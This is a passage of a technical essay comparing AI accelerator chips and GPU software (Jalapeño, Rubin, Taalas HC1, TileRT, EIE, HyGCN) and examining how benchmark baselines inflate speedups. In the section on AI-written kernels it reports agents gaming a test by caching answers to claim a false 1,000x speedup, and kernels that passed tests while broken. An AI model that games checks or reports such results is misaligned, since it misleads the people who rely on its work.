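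Jalapeño can reach 700 tokens per second for one user, so at 169 it can still serve many users at once. It processes 12,258 tokens per second per kilowatt at that speed, 62% of its peak, while the GB300 is down to 1% of its own peak. The 104x is therefore the original 1.7x multiplied by about 62. At 170 tokens per second, the ratio would be infinite, since the GB300 could not serve anyone that fast.

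OpenAI's other figures suggest that the GB300 system was serving only one user at that point. A 9,000-token request finished in 5.99 seconds works out to about 1,500 tokens per second. At 118 tokens per second per kilowatt, that takes 12.7 kilowatts, roughly the rated power of nine GPUs. Running a large service this way would make little sense, and the 1.7x figure is more relevant to an operator who can accept a slower speed. The higher speeds matter more for AI agents, which may have to finish one step before they can start the next.

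The 104x also depends on a software setting. OpenAI ran the comparison without multi-token prediction, in which a model drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them together. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) shows the GB300 reaching 300 tokens per second per user on DeepSeek R1 with the same prompt and answer lengths, in a comparison with a system that did use multi-token prediction. If the GB300 can reach 300, it should do much better than 118 at 169 tokens per second per user, and the ratio there should be much smaller than 104x.

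Still, Jalapeño did well even when only its rivals used multi-token prediction. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, compared it with Nvidia, AMD and Google chips under those conditions and found that it beat Nvidia's Blackwell on performance per watt in almost every scenario. They watched the benchmark run in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the models' answers to a set of maths problems were as good as on Nvidia chips. But OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and nobody had yet run the chip on SemiAnalysis's newer test, which replays long coding sessions by AI agents. Those sessions put far more strain on memory than one prompt of 8,000 tokens.

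OpenAI calculated its energy figures from each chip's power rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. In these tests, it measured Jalapeño drawing at most 550 watts. Using that measurement instead would improve Jalapeño's figures by at least 1.27x, but Nvidia's chips may also draw less than their ratings, so comparing the chips by rating is probably fairer.

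### Rubin as the rival

Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* that Nvidia had already superseded the chip OpenAI chose for comparison. Its successor, Rubin, was starting to reach customers in August 2026, when Jalapeño existed only as engineering samples. OpenAI planned to begin deploying Jalapeño by the end of the year. Shan and colleagues therefore called the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair" and pointed out that Rubin delivers 5.4x as much performance per megawatt as the GB200.

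Rubin and Jalapeño also both use HBM4, a newer generation of memory than Blackwell's. Rubin's memory bandwidth is well over twice the GB300's. Since the speed of writing an answer depends mostly on memory bandwidth, some of Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell must come from newer memory rather than from specialisation.

The 5.4x has the same weakness as OpenAI's 104x. Ibarra and colleagues describe it in their introduction as Rubin's lead over the GB200, but in their detailed comparison it is the lead over the GB300 at 300 tokens per second per user, the highest speed the GB300 can reach. The GB200 can't reach that speed. Rubin's lead over the GB300 is close to 2x at speeds up to 100 tokens per second and about 4x at 200. The Rubin results come from the cloud company CoreWeave, which tested a pre-production system, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them.

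Other tests give higher ratios. CoreWeave advertised up to 10x over the GB200, but Ibarra and colleagues traced that figure to a comparison with the GB200 running its 2025 software. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims up to 30x over the GB300 on agent sessions, which Jalapeño has not yet been tested on. Depending on the test, Nvidia's new GPU is therefore 2x to 30x better than its older ones, which covers most of the range that Hatfield-Dodds gave for custom chips.

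On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's peak throughput per watt is 1.7x the GB300's, and Rubin's is nearly 2x the GB300's at ordinary speeds. That would make Jalapeño and Rubin about equal, or put Rubin slightly ahead. The two ratios aren't quite comparable, because OpenAI counted only the chips' rated power and all the tokens processed, while Ibarra and colleagues counted the data centre's whole power supply and only the tokens written. Jalapeño is probably still faster for a single user. It reaches 700 tokens per second, twice the highest speed for which Ibarra and colleagues give a Rubin result, without using multi-token prediction.

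### A model built into the circuits

The Canadian startup Taalas has specialised a chip much further than OpenAI has. Its HC1 runs only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024. Taalas founder Ljubisa Bajic announced the chip in February 2026 and gives its speed as 17,000 tokens per second per user in *The path to ubiquitous AI*.

In the HC1, the weights are part of the circuits that do the multiplying, so the chip never fetches them from memory. This also lets Taalas leave out some of the most expensive parts of an AI chip, including stacked memory and liquid cooling. The HC1 is made on an older manufacturing process than current GPUs. Taalas lists it as a 6-nanometre chip of 815 square millimetres, with 53 billion transistors.

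At 17,000 tokens per second, each token takes 59 microseconds. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, which must run in order, so the chip computes each layer in less than 2 microseconds. An A100 takes about 4.5 microseconds for a single small matrix multiplication.

Cerebras and Groq, with their large on-chip memories, also sell speed for individual users. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, by a writer who works for Taalas as a contractor, puts them at about 2,000 and 600 tokens per second on the same model in February 2026. By those figures, the HC1 would be 8.5x as fast as Cerebras and 28x as fast as Groq. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured the Cerebras and Groq speeds on public services, whereas Taalas measured its own chip and the Nvidia GPUs. All the tests used prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens.

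Cerebras has hardly become faster on this model since August 2024, when *Cerebras Inference* (Willison, 2024) reported a reply at 1,833 tokens per second. Its chip is 57 times the size of an H100 and can read its on-chip memory at 21,000 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. With 16-bit weights, that would be enough for 1.3 million tokens per second, so memory bandwidth can't be what limits Cerebras to 2,000. Once a chip no longer has to wait for weights, other delays limit its speed, such as moving results between its parts.

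The comparison with GPUs is less certain because, as with the first TPU, much of the claimed speedup may come from the number format. According to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), Taalas claimed 73x the speed of Nvidia's H200 at a tenth of the power, which implies 233 tokens per second for the H200. That figure looks reasonable for 16-bit weights, since the H200 can read 4.8 terabytes per second and could therefore produce at most 300 tokens per second for one user. But the HC1 does not use 16-bit weights. With 4-bit weights, the H200's limit would be 1,200 tokens per second, and the HC1 would be 14x as fast as an H200 running at that limit.

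The B200, a newer GPU from the Blackwell generation, reads 8 terabytes per second from memory. With 4-bit weights, this limits it to 2,000 tokens per second for one user, so the HC1 is at least 8.5x faster than a single B200 that writes one token at a time. GPUs run below their limits on small models. Chen's tuned H100 reached about a third of its limit, and the HC1 would be 25x faster than a B200 that reached the same fraction.

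### What the HC1 gives up

The HC1 stores some of its weights in 3 bits and the rest in 6. A 3-bit weight can take only eight values. Bajic admits that the answers are somewhat worse than those of the same model on a GPU, and Kaitchup found a clear loss of quality. Taalas plans to use a standard 4-bit format in its next generation of chips, which should reduce the loss.

The HC1 can run only Llama 3.1 8B, which CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) calls its main downside. Customers can adjust the model slightly with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and can choose how much text it takes into account. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months, but Llama 3.1 8B was already 19 months old when the HC1 appeared.

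The model on the HC1 was also small. DeepSeek R1 has 84 times as many weights, so at the HC1's density it would need more than 80 chips. Kaitchup reports about 12,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek R1 spread over many Taalas chips, but that figure comes from a simulation. Taalas's second-generation chip is meant for models of about 20 billion weights, according to CBINEWS.

Taalas let the public try the HC1, and Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, found it so fast that a video of the demonstration would have looked like a screenshot. The demonstration is good evidence that the speed is real, but it didn't measure power, cost or how many people the chip can serve. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* described the HC1 as a technology demonstrator. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reported that AMD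 agreed in August 2026 to buy the company.

A speed of 17,000 tokens per second for one user is a poor guide to total throughput. Suppose an H200 with 4-bit weights serves 100 users, each with a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer. Halfway through the answers, each conversation has 1,500 tokens and a cache of about 0.2 gigabytes. To generate one token for every user, the GPU reads 4 gigabytes of weights and 20 gigabytes of cache, which takes 5 milliseconds. Each user gets about 200 tokens per second, for a total of about 20,000.

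If the HC1 serves one user at a time, its total is 17,000 tokens per second, slightly less than the GPU's 20,000, though that is a theoretical maximum that a real H200 would fall short of. The HC1 might raise its total by working on several users' tokens in different layers at once, but it would also have to store every conversation's cache. At the usual 16 bits per number, the cache for a 2,000-token conversation takes up 262 megabytes, which is a lot for a chip without external memory. The HC1's 73x speedup for one user could therefore easily shrink to 1x or 2x in total output when there are many users.

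### Faster software for the same GPUs

New software can also make existing GPUs much faster for individual users. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta's Llama 4 Maverick* reports that eight B200s produced more than 1,000 tokens per second for one user with a model of 400 billion weights, as measured by Artificial Analysis. New software had made the same hardware 4x faster, partly by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to check. Comparing a custom chip with a GPU running the old software would have overstated the custom chip's speedup by a factor of four.

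Chen found that launching kernels one by one slows down a GPU that serves a single user. The GPU also loses time between kernels, when it has to store its results and start again. A program called TileRT avoids both delays by turning the whole model into a single kernel that runs until the answer is complete. Different parts of the GPU fetch data, calculate and communicate at the same time, and pass their results along without sending them to external memory.

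SemiAnalysis tested TileRT in August 2026 on GLM-5, a Chinese model with 744 billion weights. With prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens, eight B200s running TileRT reached 494 tokens per second for one user. The best result with ordinary software was 256, or 136 at the same 8-bit precision as TileRT. TileRT was 1.9 to 3.6 times as fast, which is about the same gain as Jalapeño, a new chip, made over Blackwell.

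Generating each token with GLM-5 requires reading about 42 gigabytes of weights at that precision, so the B200s' combined bandwidth would allow roughly 1,500 tokens per second, three times what TileRT achieved.

TileRT has some of the drawbacks of a custom chip. It can serve only one request at a time on each group of GPUs, and supporting a new model takes programmers a lot of work. With longer prompts of 8,000 tokens, it gave one user 340 tokens per second but processed only 160 tokens per second in total per GPU. A GB300 with ordinary software gave each of 12 users 154 tokens per second and processed 240 per GPU. Unlike a custom chip, the GPUs can be switched back to ordinary software when demand changes. Two Chinese companies, Xiaomi and Z.ai, already use TileRT to sell faster versions of their models.

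Besides improving its GPU software, Nvidia paid a reported $20 billion in December 2025 to license Groq's technology and announced a chip based on it three months later, according to CBINEWS. SemiAnalysis expects chips like Cerebras's to stay ahead for customers who want the highest possible speed at any price, because software can bring a GPU closer to its memory limit but can't raise that limit.

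### How the 2x to 50x range holds up

The range is now too high for throughput. OpenAI reports Jalapeño's results per kilowatt, but multiplying them by each chip's power rating gives the throughput per chip. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño processes about 13,700 tokens per second and the GB300 about 16,500, so Jalapeño has 0.8x the throughput. The ratio is also 0.8x on Kimi K2.5, and 1.1x on GPT-OSS. Google's Ironwood was only about 5% ahead of the competing Nvidia chip at the slow end of SemiAnalysis's earlier test. Among chips for familiar networks, the first TPU had a speedup well above 2x, but only over a GPU that Nvidia had not designed for neural networks.

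The case for custom chips is stronger on energy, though most of the evidence puts the gain at or below the bottom of the range. Jalapeño's gain of 1.5x to 1.9x over Blackwell is just short of 2x, and Rubin may cancel it. The HC1 could do much better. If it uses a tenth of an H200's power, it produces about 8x as many tokens per joule as the H200 serving 100 users in the example above. That is far below the 730x that Taalas's two figures imply for a GPU serving one person. The 8x estimate also relies on Taalas's own power claim and compares the HC1 with a GPU that Nvidia has since replaced twice.

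For single-user speed, the range of 2x to 50x still looks about right. Jalapeño's gain of 2.7x to 4.1x over Blackwell is at the low end, and better GPU software or Rubin could erase much of it. The HC1 is probably 10x to 25x faster than one well-tuned B200 on the single model it runs. Hatfield-Dodds had guessed that about one order of magnitude remained for familiar tasks, mostly from building hardware for a specific model, and the HC1 applies that idea more literally than any other chip sold so far.

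## Why do some network designs run badly on GPUs, and how much can software recover?

GPUs work best when multiplying large matrices with few zeros. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications but involves only two million input numbers, so the GPU can use each number a thousand times. The million results don't depend on one another, so the GPU can work on thousands of them at once.

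Nvidia's GPUs run threads (separate strands of a program) in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together. If half of a group needs one branch and half needs another, the group runs both branches in turn, with half its threads idle each time. Scattered data causes a similar loss. When 32 threads read 32 neighbouring 4-byte numbers, the GPU fetches 128 bytes and uses them all. If the numbers are far apart, it fetches at least 32 bytes for each one, or 1,024 in total, and uses an eighth of them.

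Several kinds of network don't fit this pattern. After pruning, a network's remaining weights are in unpredictable places, and the GPU has to look up where each one belongs. Since the A100, Nvidia's GPUs have been able to skip zeros, which at best doubles the speed, but only if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Graph networks, which handle data such as molecules and road maps, have a similar problem because each point collects data from neighbours that may be anywhere in memory. The number of neighbours also varies, so one point may have three while another has 3,000.

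Recurrent networks, like the LSTMs on Google's first TPU, must finish each step before starting the next. A matrix multiplication takes at least about 4.5 microseconds on an A100, so 10,000 steps take at least 45 milliseconds, however little arithmetic each involves. In spiking networks, which imitate brain cells, a neuron does nothing until a pulse reaches it. If 2% of the neurons are active, a GPU can either update all of them and waste 98% of the work, or gather the active ones from scattered locations in memory.

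A mixture-of-experts network sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, so the weights a token needs aren't known until the program runs. DeepSeek R1 is built this way, which shows that a design can succeed without fitting GPUs perfectly.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Hooker's earliest example is the analytical engine, a programmable computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. Babbage never built it, partly because the parts were hard to make precisely enough, and others had to rediscover its main ideas a century later.

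Researchers had most of the algorithms for deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the field did not accept these networks as promising until the 2010s. Hooker blames much of this delay on CPUs, which multiply matrices slowly because they pass data through a narrow channel to memory. Most specialised AI computers in the 1980s were for logic programs in LISP and Prolog, which suited the rival approach of writing rules for a machine to follow. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with a handful of GPUs.

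It is hard to know how much of the delay hardware caused. Neural networks in the 1990s also lacked the huge collections of labelled images that later helped them succeed, and Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to say whether an idea would have succeeded on other machines. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, points out that the lottery can also speed up research by concentrating effort on ideas that existing hardware can already run, as happened with deep learning after AlexNet.

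Hooker's argument implies that some good designs look bad only because no suitable chip exists, which supports the upper end of Hatfield-Dodds's range. But the argument also covers software, which is much easier to change than a chip.

### Capsule networks

Hooker's modern example is the capsule network, which Geoffrey Hinton and others introduced in 2017 for recognising images. A capsule represents a feature with a small group of numbers, instead of the single number used in an ordinary convolutional network, so it can also record things like the feature's position and angle. The network then routes each capsule's output to capsules in the next layer based on how well the capsules' predictions agree.

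A capsule convolution requires many small matrix multiplications, whereas a normal convolution amounts to one large one. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, reported that capsule convolutions ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and TPUs. They blamed the software at least as much as the chips. Making code run fast on an accelerator takes so much work that programmers concentrate on a few standard kernels, and researchers who need anything else face what they called a "performance cliff".

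Compilers that write new kernels automatically did not reliably solve the problem. In one test, after an hour of searching, the compiler's code for an ordinary convolution was still 8x slower than it should have been. In another case, a 17-minute search produced code faster than hand-tuned GPU code, but that search covered one kernel, and a network may need many. The fastest option Barham and Isard found for capsules was to rearrange the data so that standard kernels could handle it, which meant copying about 100 times as much data as necessary. If memory bandwidth was the limit, the GPU may have been running this step up to 100x slower than it could have, because of the software rather than the chip.

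Later work recovered some of the loss. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks*, reorganised the small multiplications so that Nvidia's software could run them in batches. This cut a training step for a five-layer network on a Titan X GPU from 2,220 milliseconds to 510, a 4.4x speedup. A version using a kernel they wrote themselves took 520 milliseconds. They didn't calculate how fast the GPU could have run the step, so it isn't clear how much of the loss remained.

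Capsule networks may not have been worth adopting anyway. Smith (2020), in *Are capsules a good idea?*, tried to build a probabilistic version and found conceptual problems with capsules that faster hardware would not have fixed.

### Mamba's scan

Mamba is a recurrent alternative to the transformer that runs well on GPUs. It keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far, called the state. For each new token, it multiplies the old state by a factor and adds a term that depends on the token. Earlier networks of this family used the same factor at every step, so they could replace the step-by-step updates with a single convolution. In Mamba, the factor also depends on the token, which lets the network ignore a filler word or discard information that is no longer useful. Because the factor changes from token to token, Mamba can't use the convolution.

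The solution is an old algorithm called a parallel scan. Suppose the state starts at zero, and each step halves it and adds the next input. The inputs 8, 4, 2 and 6 then give the states 8, 8, 6 and 9. The first two steps together divide the starting state by 4 and add 8, and the last two divide the state by 4 and add 7. A GPU can work out both of these combined steps at once, then apply the second to the result of the first, which gives 8/4 + 7 = 9. It can compute the third state at the same time as the fourth, so four steps take two rounds.

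*Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022) explains that, for an earlier network, the time to process a sequence grows only with the logarithm of its length if there are enough processors. The simplest parallel method takes 10 rounds for a sequence of 1,024 inputs. It also does about 10 times as much arithmetic as processing the inputs one at a time, according to the formula in *SSM-RDU* (2025), but other versions avoid most of the extra work.

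*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) combines the parallel scan with careful use of memory. The model's state holds 16 numbers for every number in the input, and a standard program writes all of them to the GPU's external memory. Mamba's kernel keeps them in the small, fast memory on the chip and writes out only the final results. During training, it recalculates the intermediate states when it needs them again, which is quicker than storing them.

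The kernel was "up to 20-40×" faster than a standard scan in PyTorch, the software framework that most researchers use, but that figure covers only the scan. Gu and Dao claim a speedup of only up to 3x over previous methods for this family of networks on an A100. The 40x mostly reflects how badly the standard program used the GPU.

Software could do this for Mamba because its equations let two steps merge into one step of the same kind. An LSTM's steps don't merge like this because each one puts the state through a nonlinear function. Designers of a new network can often choose equations that software can rearrange for a GPU, but that restricts what they can try.

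Programmers also have to keep reworking the software as GPUs change. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) describes a problem with the official training kernel for Mamba-3, a later version of Mamba. On Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the compiler tries to allocate 544 columns of a special on-chip memory that has only 512. The kernel then fails to compile at its normal settings and falls back to a method that is 38.7x slower, according to a bug report. Programmers have written a fix for the memory problem, but current releases of the compiler don't include it. Such a fix would probably be released quickly if the problem affected a popular transformer.

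### Kernels written by AI

Few people can write kernels as good as Mamba's, so an unusual network may run slowly because no expert has worked on it. AI models have begun to do this work. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had a team of AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 write kernels for one Nvidia B200. People set up the process and redirected the agents when they got stuck, but wrote none of the kernel code.

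Two of the kernels were for DeepSeek-V3.2, a transformer with an irregular form of attention. For each token, the model picks the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens and reads only those, wherever they are in memory. The third kernel was for a mixture-of-experts layer. FlashInfer, in the table, is a library of kernels tuned by specialists.

| Operation | FlashInfer over PyTorch | AI-written over PyTorch | AI-written over FlashInfer |
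|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the tokens | 52x | 1,101x | 21x |
| Attention to those tokens | 10x | 181x | 18x |
| Mixture of experts | 47x | 93x | 2.0x |

In the official test of the contest for which the team wrote these kernels, the mixture-of-experts kernel was 1.71x faster than FlashInfer.

The 1,101x speedup comes partly from skipping work. If a conversation has no more than 2,048 tokens, there is nothing to pick, so the AI-written kernel returns all of them without calculating scores. The PyTorch program calculates the scores anyway. In 69 of the 128 test cases, every conversation was that short, and the kernel was between 477x and 5,366x faster. In the other 59, at least one conversation was longer, and the speedup was between 107x and 756x. The shortcut is legitimate because the answer is the same, but a programmer could have added it to the PyTorch version too.

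Some other speedups were false. In early runs, the agents reported a speedup of more than 1,000x on the mixture-of-experts layer because their kernel stored its first answer and returned it whenever the test repeated the same input. Luo and colleagues added rules against this.

AI-written kernels can also contain errors that the usual tests miss. Shah and Shrestha checked 2,638 kernels from a public collection that had all passed the collection's own tests, and found that 39.5% were clearly broken. Most of these turned an infinity or an error value into an ordinary number, which could hide a fault during training. If this type of error isn't counted, 8.7% were broken.

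Models have quickly become better at this. In January 2026, *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) reported that GPT-5 failed in ten attempts to write a correct attention kernel using expert techniques. The model also tended to use old instructions on new GPUs, because its training data had few examples of the newer instructions. This problem would be worse on a custom chip, although Luo and colleagues helped their agents by giving them a reference guide to the B200. In April, the best attention kernel in *AdaExplore* (2026) was 18x faster than PyTorch but still 6.5x slower than FlashInfer's.

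AI may have found most of the speed that GPUs can offer for one unusual operation. AlphaFold 3, a network that predicts the structure of proteins, updates what it knows about each pair of points in a protein by considering every possible third point. Programmers had competed to write the fastest kernel for this. An AI-written kernel in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) beat the best human entries by more than 15% on all four types of GPU tested, and ran in 1,161 microseconds on the H100. By October, *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) listed its own kernel at 1,129 microseconds, the rival system K-Search at 1,131 and the best eligible public entry at 1,128. These times are so close that there is probably little left to gain, though the searches may all have missed the same better method.

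### Separating the software gap from the hardware gap

A chip's speedup over untuned GPU code combines two gains:

chip over untuned GPU = (tuned GPU over untuned GPU) × (chip over tuned GPU)

The first factor is the software gap, which GPU owners can close without buying anything. Only the second factor, the hardware gap, is a reason to build a custom chip.

Suppose a chip built for DeepSeek's irregular attention could process eight tokens in 13 microseconds. The AI-written kernel took 26 microseconds to do the same job on a B200 GPU. The average speedups in the table imply about 4,700 microseconds for PyTorch and 460 for FlashInfer.

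| Program on the B200 | Time | Speedup of the invented chip |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 4,700 µs | 360x |
| FlashInfer | 460 µs | 35x |
| AI-written kernel | 26 µs | 2x |

The 360x gap is a software gap of 181x multiplied by a hardware gap of 2x. Even a careful comparison with an expert library would have given 35x, because the library's version of this operation was far from the best the GPU could do.

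The 2x may still be too high, since someone could write a better kernel. Memory bandwidth sets a rough lower limit on the time. Each of the eight tokens has to read 2,048 entries of at least 512 numbers, which at 16 bits per number is about 17 megabytes in total. A B200 can read that in 2.1 microseconds. No real kernel would reach that limit, because launching a kernel alone takes a few microseconds, but the AI-written one takes 12 times as long. Luo and colleagues found that their kernel filled only about 10% of the GPU's slots for threads, and that neither arithmetic nor memory bandwidth limited its speed. If someone got the time down to 13 microseconds, the invented chip would have no advantage.

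The chip's software may also be immature, in which case the comparison understates the hardware gap. The fairest test is therefore to put similar effort into both sides' software and report how far each side is from its own limits. The DNA comparison described earlier did not do this.

The baseline matters for recurrent networks too. The same contest included Gated DeltaNet, a relative of Mamba. *AI-Assisted Gated DeltaNet Optimization on NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) explains that the organisers scored Gated DeltaNet kernels against a simple reference program, so an entry could score well and still be slower than FlashInfer. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) found little left to gain over FlashInfer's kernel for generating answers, because experts had already tuned it well.

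Better software alone can produce speedups across almost all of the 10x to 1000x range. The speedup was up to 40x for Mamba's scan and 93x to 1,101x for the DeepSeek kernels. A 100x speedup over ordinary PyTorch code is therefore weak evidence for a new chip.

### Would a successor to the transformer need new hardware?

A minority of AI safety researchers expect human-level AI to come from a design very different from today's language models, perhaps one closer to the human brain. If they are right, it matters whether the GPUs already in data centres could run that design.

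Those who expect GPUs to work well enough concede that a better chip for the new design would be possible. But they think researchers would do the necessary software work while the design still looked unimpressive. They point out that GPUs were made for graphics and that people already use them for many algorithms that aren't neural networks. A more cautious version of this view is that almost any design can be rewritten to suit GPUs, but someone has to work out how, which could take years if the original form is very slow.

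The opposing view is that a design far enough from deep learning might need a new type of hardware, though this is more a question than a prediction. It might not matter if the design were efficient enough. One forecast is that human-level AI could be trained on something like a single gaming GPU. If a GPU ran such a design 100x less efficiently than that forecast assumes, training would need the equivalent of 100 gaming GPUs, which many companies and universities could afford.

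Mamba is good evidence for the first view, since replacing its slow standard program with a better one made it fast on the same GPU. But Gu and Dao designed the network and its kernel together, and people hear less about designs that nobody managed to speed up. Software is least likely to speed up a network with long chains of small nonlinear steps, or one in which only a few scattered neurons are active at a time. For these networks, the hardware gap could be much larger than the 2x in the example above.

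## Have custom chips for unusual networks reached 10x to 1000x?

Engineers have designed hardware for several kinds of networks that run poorly on GPUs, and the published speedups span Hatfield-Dodds's whole 10x to 1000x range and extend beyond it. The largest speedups are usually relative to a CPU, slow software or an older design of the same type. Many of them also come from simulations of unbuilt chips.

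### Pruned networks

Han, Liu and colleagues (2016) report in *EIE* that their accelerator for pruned networks was 189x faster than an Intel Core i7 CPU and 13x faster than an Nvidia Titan X GPU. They tested it on nine layers from three networks, two for image recognition (AlexNet and VGG-16) and one for writing captions. They did not build the chip, so the speeds come from a cycle-by-cycle simulation of the design, and the power and area come from a circuit layout.

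Pruning left between 4% and 25% of the weights in these layers. Each remaining weight is a 4-bit code that points to one of 16 shared values, so the whole layer fits in on-chip memory. The design divides the layer's rows among 64 small units. A control circuit sends each nonzero input to all the units, and each unit multiplies it by the weights it holds for that input. Zero inputs, about 70% of inputs in typical networks, require almost no work. Some units have more weights to process than others for a given input, so each has a queue of up to eight inputs to keep it busy.

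For the headline figures, the CPU and GPU ran the original networks, with no weights removed, and processed one input at a time. But a GPU can run the pruned network too, and it can also use batches. Han and colleagues published running times for those set-ups as well, from which the average ratios can be worked out:

| What the GPU runs | EIE's speed relative to the GPU |
|---|---|
| Original network, one input at a time | 13x |
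| Pruned network, one input at a time | 4x |
| Original network, batches of 64 | 0.6x |

With batches of 64, the GPU was faster on seven of the nine layers. Han and colleagues had in mind tasks like spotting pedestrians from a moving car, where there is no time to wait for a batch to fill, so 4x is the fairest figure for those tasks. EIE is small, at 41 square millimetres, and in the simulation its speed on most layers grew almost in proportion to the number of units, up to 256. A version four times as large might therefore be 16x faster than the GPU on pruned layers.

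EIE's advantage over the GPU is larger in energy than in speed. EIE draws 0.59 watts, and Han and colleagues put its energy use at 1/3,400 of the GPU's when the GPU runs the original networks. That implies the GPU drew about 150 watts. If it drew the same power in the other set-ups, EIE would use about 1/1,000 of the GPU's energy when the GPU runs pruned layers, and about 1/150 when it runs batches of 64.

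Those ratios are well above 100x, for networks that people used in practice. But the tests covered only the fully connected layers, where every input originally fed every output, and left out the convolutions, where AlexNet and VGG-16 do most of their arithmetic. The GPU also used 32-bit weights, eight times the size of EIE's codes, and newer GPUs can use numbers with far fewer bits.

### How the baseline made HyGCN's 1,509x

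A graph network alternates between two steps. In aggregation, each point collects lists of numbers from its neighbours and merges them into one. In combination, a small neural network transforms the merged list, using the same weights for every point. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2020) found in *HyGCN* that, on a CPU, aggregation read 11.6 bytes from external memory per operation, while combination read 0.06.

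HyGCN has separate engines for aggregation and combination. The aggregation engine loads the graph in blocks and skips the parts of a block that contain no connections. It passes its results to the combination engine, a set of systolic arrays, without storing them in external memory. Like EIE, HyGCN existed only as a simulation and a circuit design, with an area of 7.8 square millimetres and a power of 6.7 watts.

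Yan and colleagues tested four types of graph network on six datasets, the largest of which had 233,000 points and 115 million connections. On average, HyGCN was 1,509x faster than a server with 24 CPU cores and 6.5x faster than an Nvidia V100.

Together, these averages suggest that the GPU was about 230x faster than the CPUs, although its memory bandwidth was only 6.6 times theirs. The main reason is that the CPU software used a single thread most of the time, leaving 23 of the 24 cores idle. If a better program had kept all the cores busy and run 24x faster, HyGCN's lead would have been 63x. Memory use gives a similar answer. HyGCN used 16 times as large a share of its bandwidth as the CPUs did, and closing that gap would reduce the lead to about 94x. (These are rough figures, because they combine averages over very different tests.)

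Yan and colleagues had already made the CPU program 2.3x faster by having it process the graph in blocks, as HyGCN does. Against the original program, an even weaker baseline, HyGCN's speedup would have been about 3,500x. Processing in blocks slowed the GPU down, so they used the original program for the GPU comparison. That program used PyTorch Geometric, a general library for graph networks, so much of the 6.5x speedup over the GPU may still come from slow software rather than from HyGCN's hardware.

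One of the tests shows how much can depend on where the clock starts. GraphSage, a type of graph network, picks 25 neighbours of each point at random and ignores the others. HyGCN does this sampling as part of its normal work, and its times include it. The CPU and GPU programs did it beforehand, and Yan and colleagues left that time out of the averages. On the largest dataset, sampling took up to 15 seconds, while HyGCN did the whole job in 0.136 seconds:

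| | Time without sampling | HyGCN's speedup | Time with sampling | HyGCN's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 0.65 s | 4.8x | 15.7 s | 115x |
| GPU | 0.0025 s | 0.02x | 15.0 s | 110x |

HyGCN is therefore either 54x slower or 110x faster than the GPU, depending on the comparison. The first is unfair to HyGCN, which did extra work. The second mostly reflects a slow sampling program. Sampling 25 neighbours for each of 233,000 points takes about 5.8 million picks for one layer, so the program made only about 390,000 picks per second. If the program were 100x faster, the GPU would need about 0.15 seconds in total and HyGCN would have almost no lead.

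Engineers have since proposed several other accelerators for graph networks. *H-GCN* (2022) describes I-GCN, which reorders the graph so that connected points are close together in memory, and AWB-GCN, which spreads the work more evenly between units.

### Networks made of lookup tables

A logic gate with two inputs has four possible input combinations, so a table with four entries describes it completely. An FPGA consists largely of bigger tables, typically with six one-bit inputs and 64 entries. A network of logic gates or small tables can therefore become a circuit directly. Each unit takes up its own piece of the chip, and the chip doesn't need instructions or external memory to run the network.

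Units in ordinary neural networks have too many input bits to be implemented as lookup tables. A unit with 100 inputs of 8 bits each would need a table with 2^800 entries, so units in table-based networks usually have only a few inputs of a few bits each.

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) get around the limit in another way. Each connection in a KAN applies its own trained curve to its input, instead of multiplying it by a weight as in an ordinary network, and each unit adds up the values it receives. If the inputs have 6 bits, one connection needs a table of 64 entries, so a unit with 100 inputs needs 100 tables, or 6,400 entries in total, plus some adders. The designer can also delete an unimportant connection without disturbing the others.

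Hoang, Gupta and Harris (2025), in *KANELÉ*, wrote software that turns a trained KAN into an FPGA circuit in this way. They report a speedup of up to 2,700x over an earlier FPGA design for KANs, which used far more of the chip to calculate the curves. The 2,700x comes from a task in which the network uses 16 measurements of a dried bean to identify which of seven varieties it is. The new circuit took 7.1 nanoseconds and the old one 18,960. ChebyUnit, the best earlier design, took 130 nanoseconds, so the speedup over it was 18x. All three were 92% accurate. The network in the new circuit has at most 46 connections.

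Hoang and colleagues also compared their circuit with other FPGA designs at recognising handwritten digits:

| Design | Accuracy | Response latency | Lookup tables used |
|---|---|---|---|
| KANELÉ | 96.3% | 9.3 ns | 3,809 |
| NeuraLUT-Assemble | 97.9% | 2.1 ns | 5,070 |
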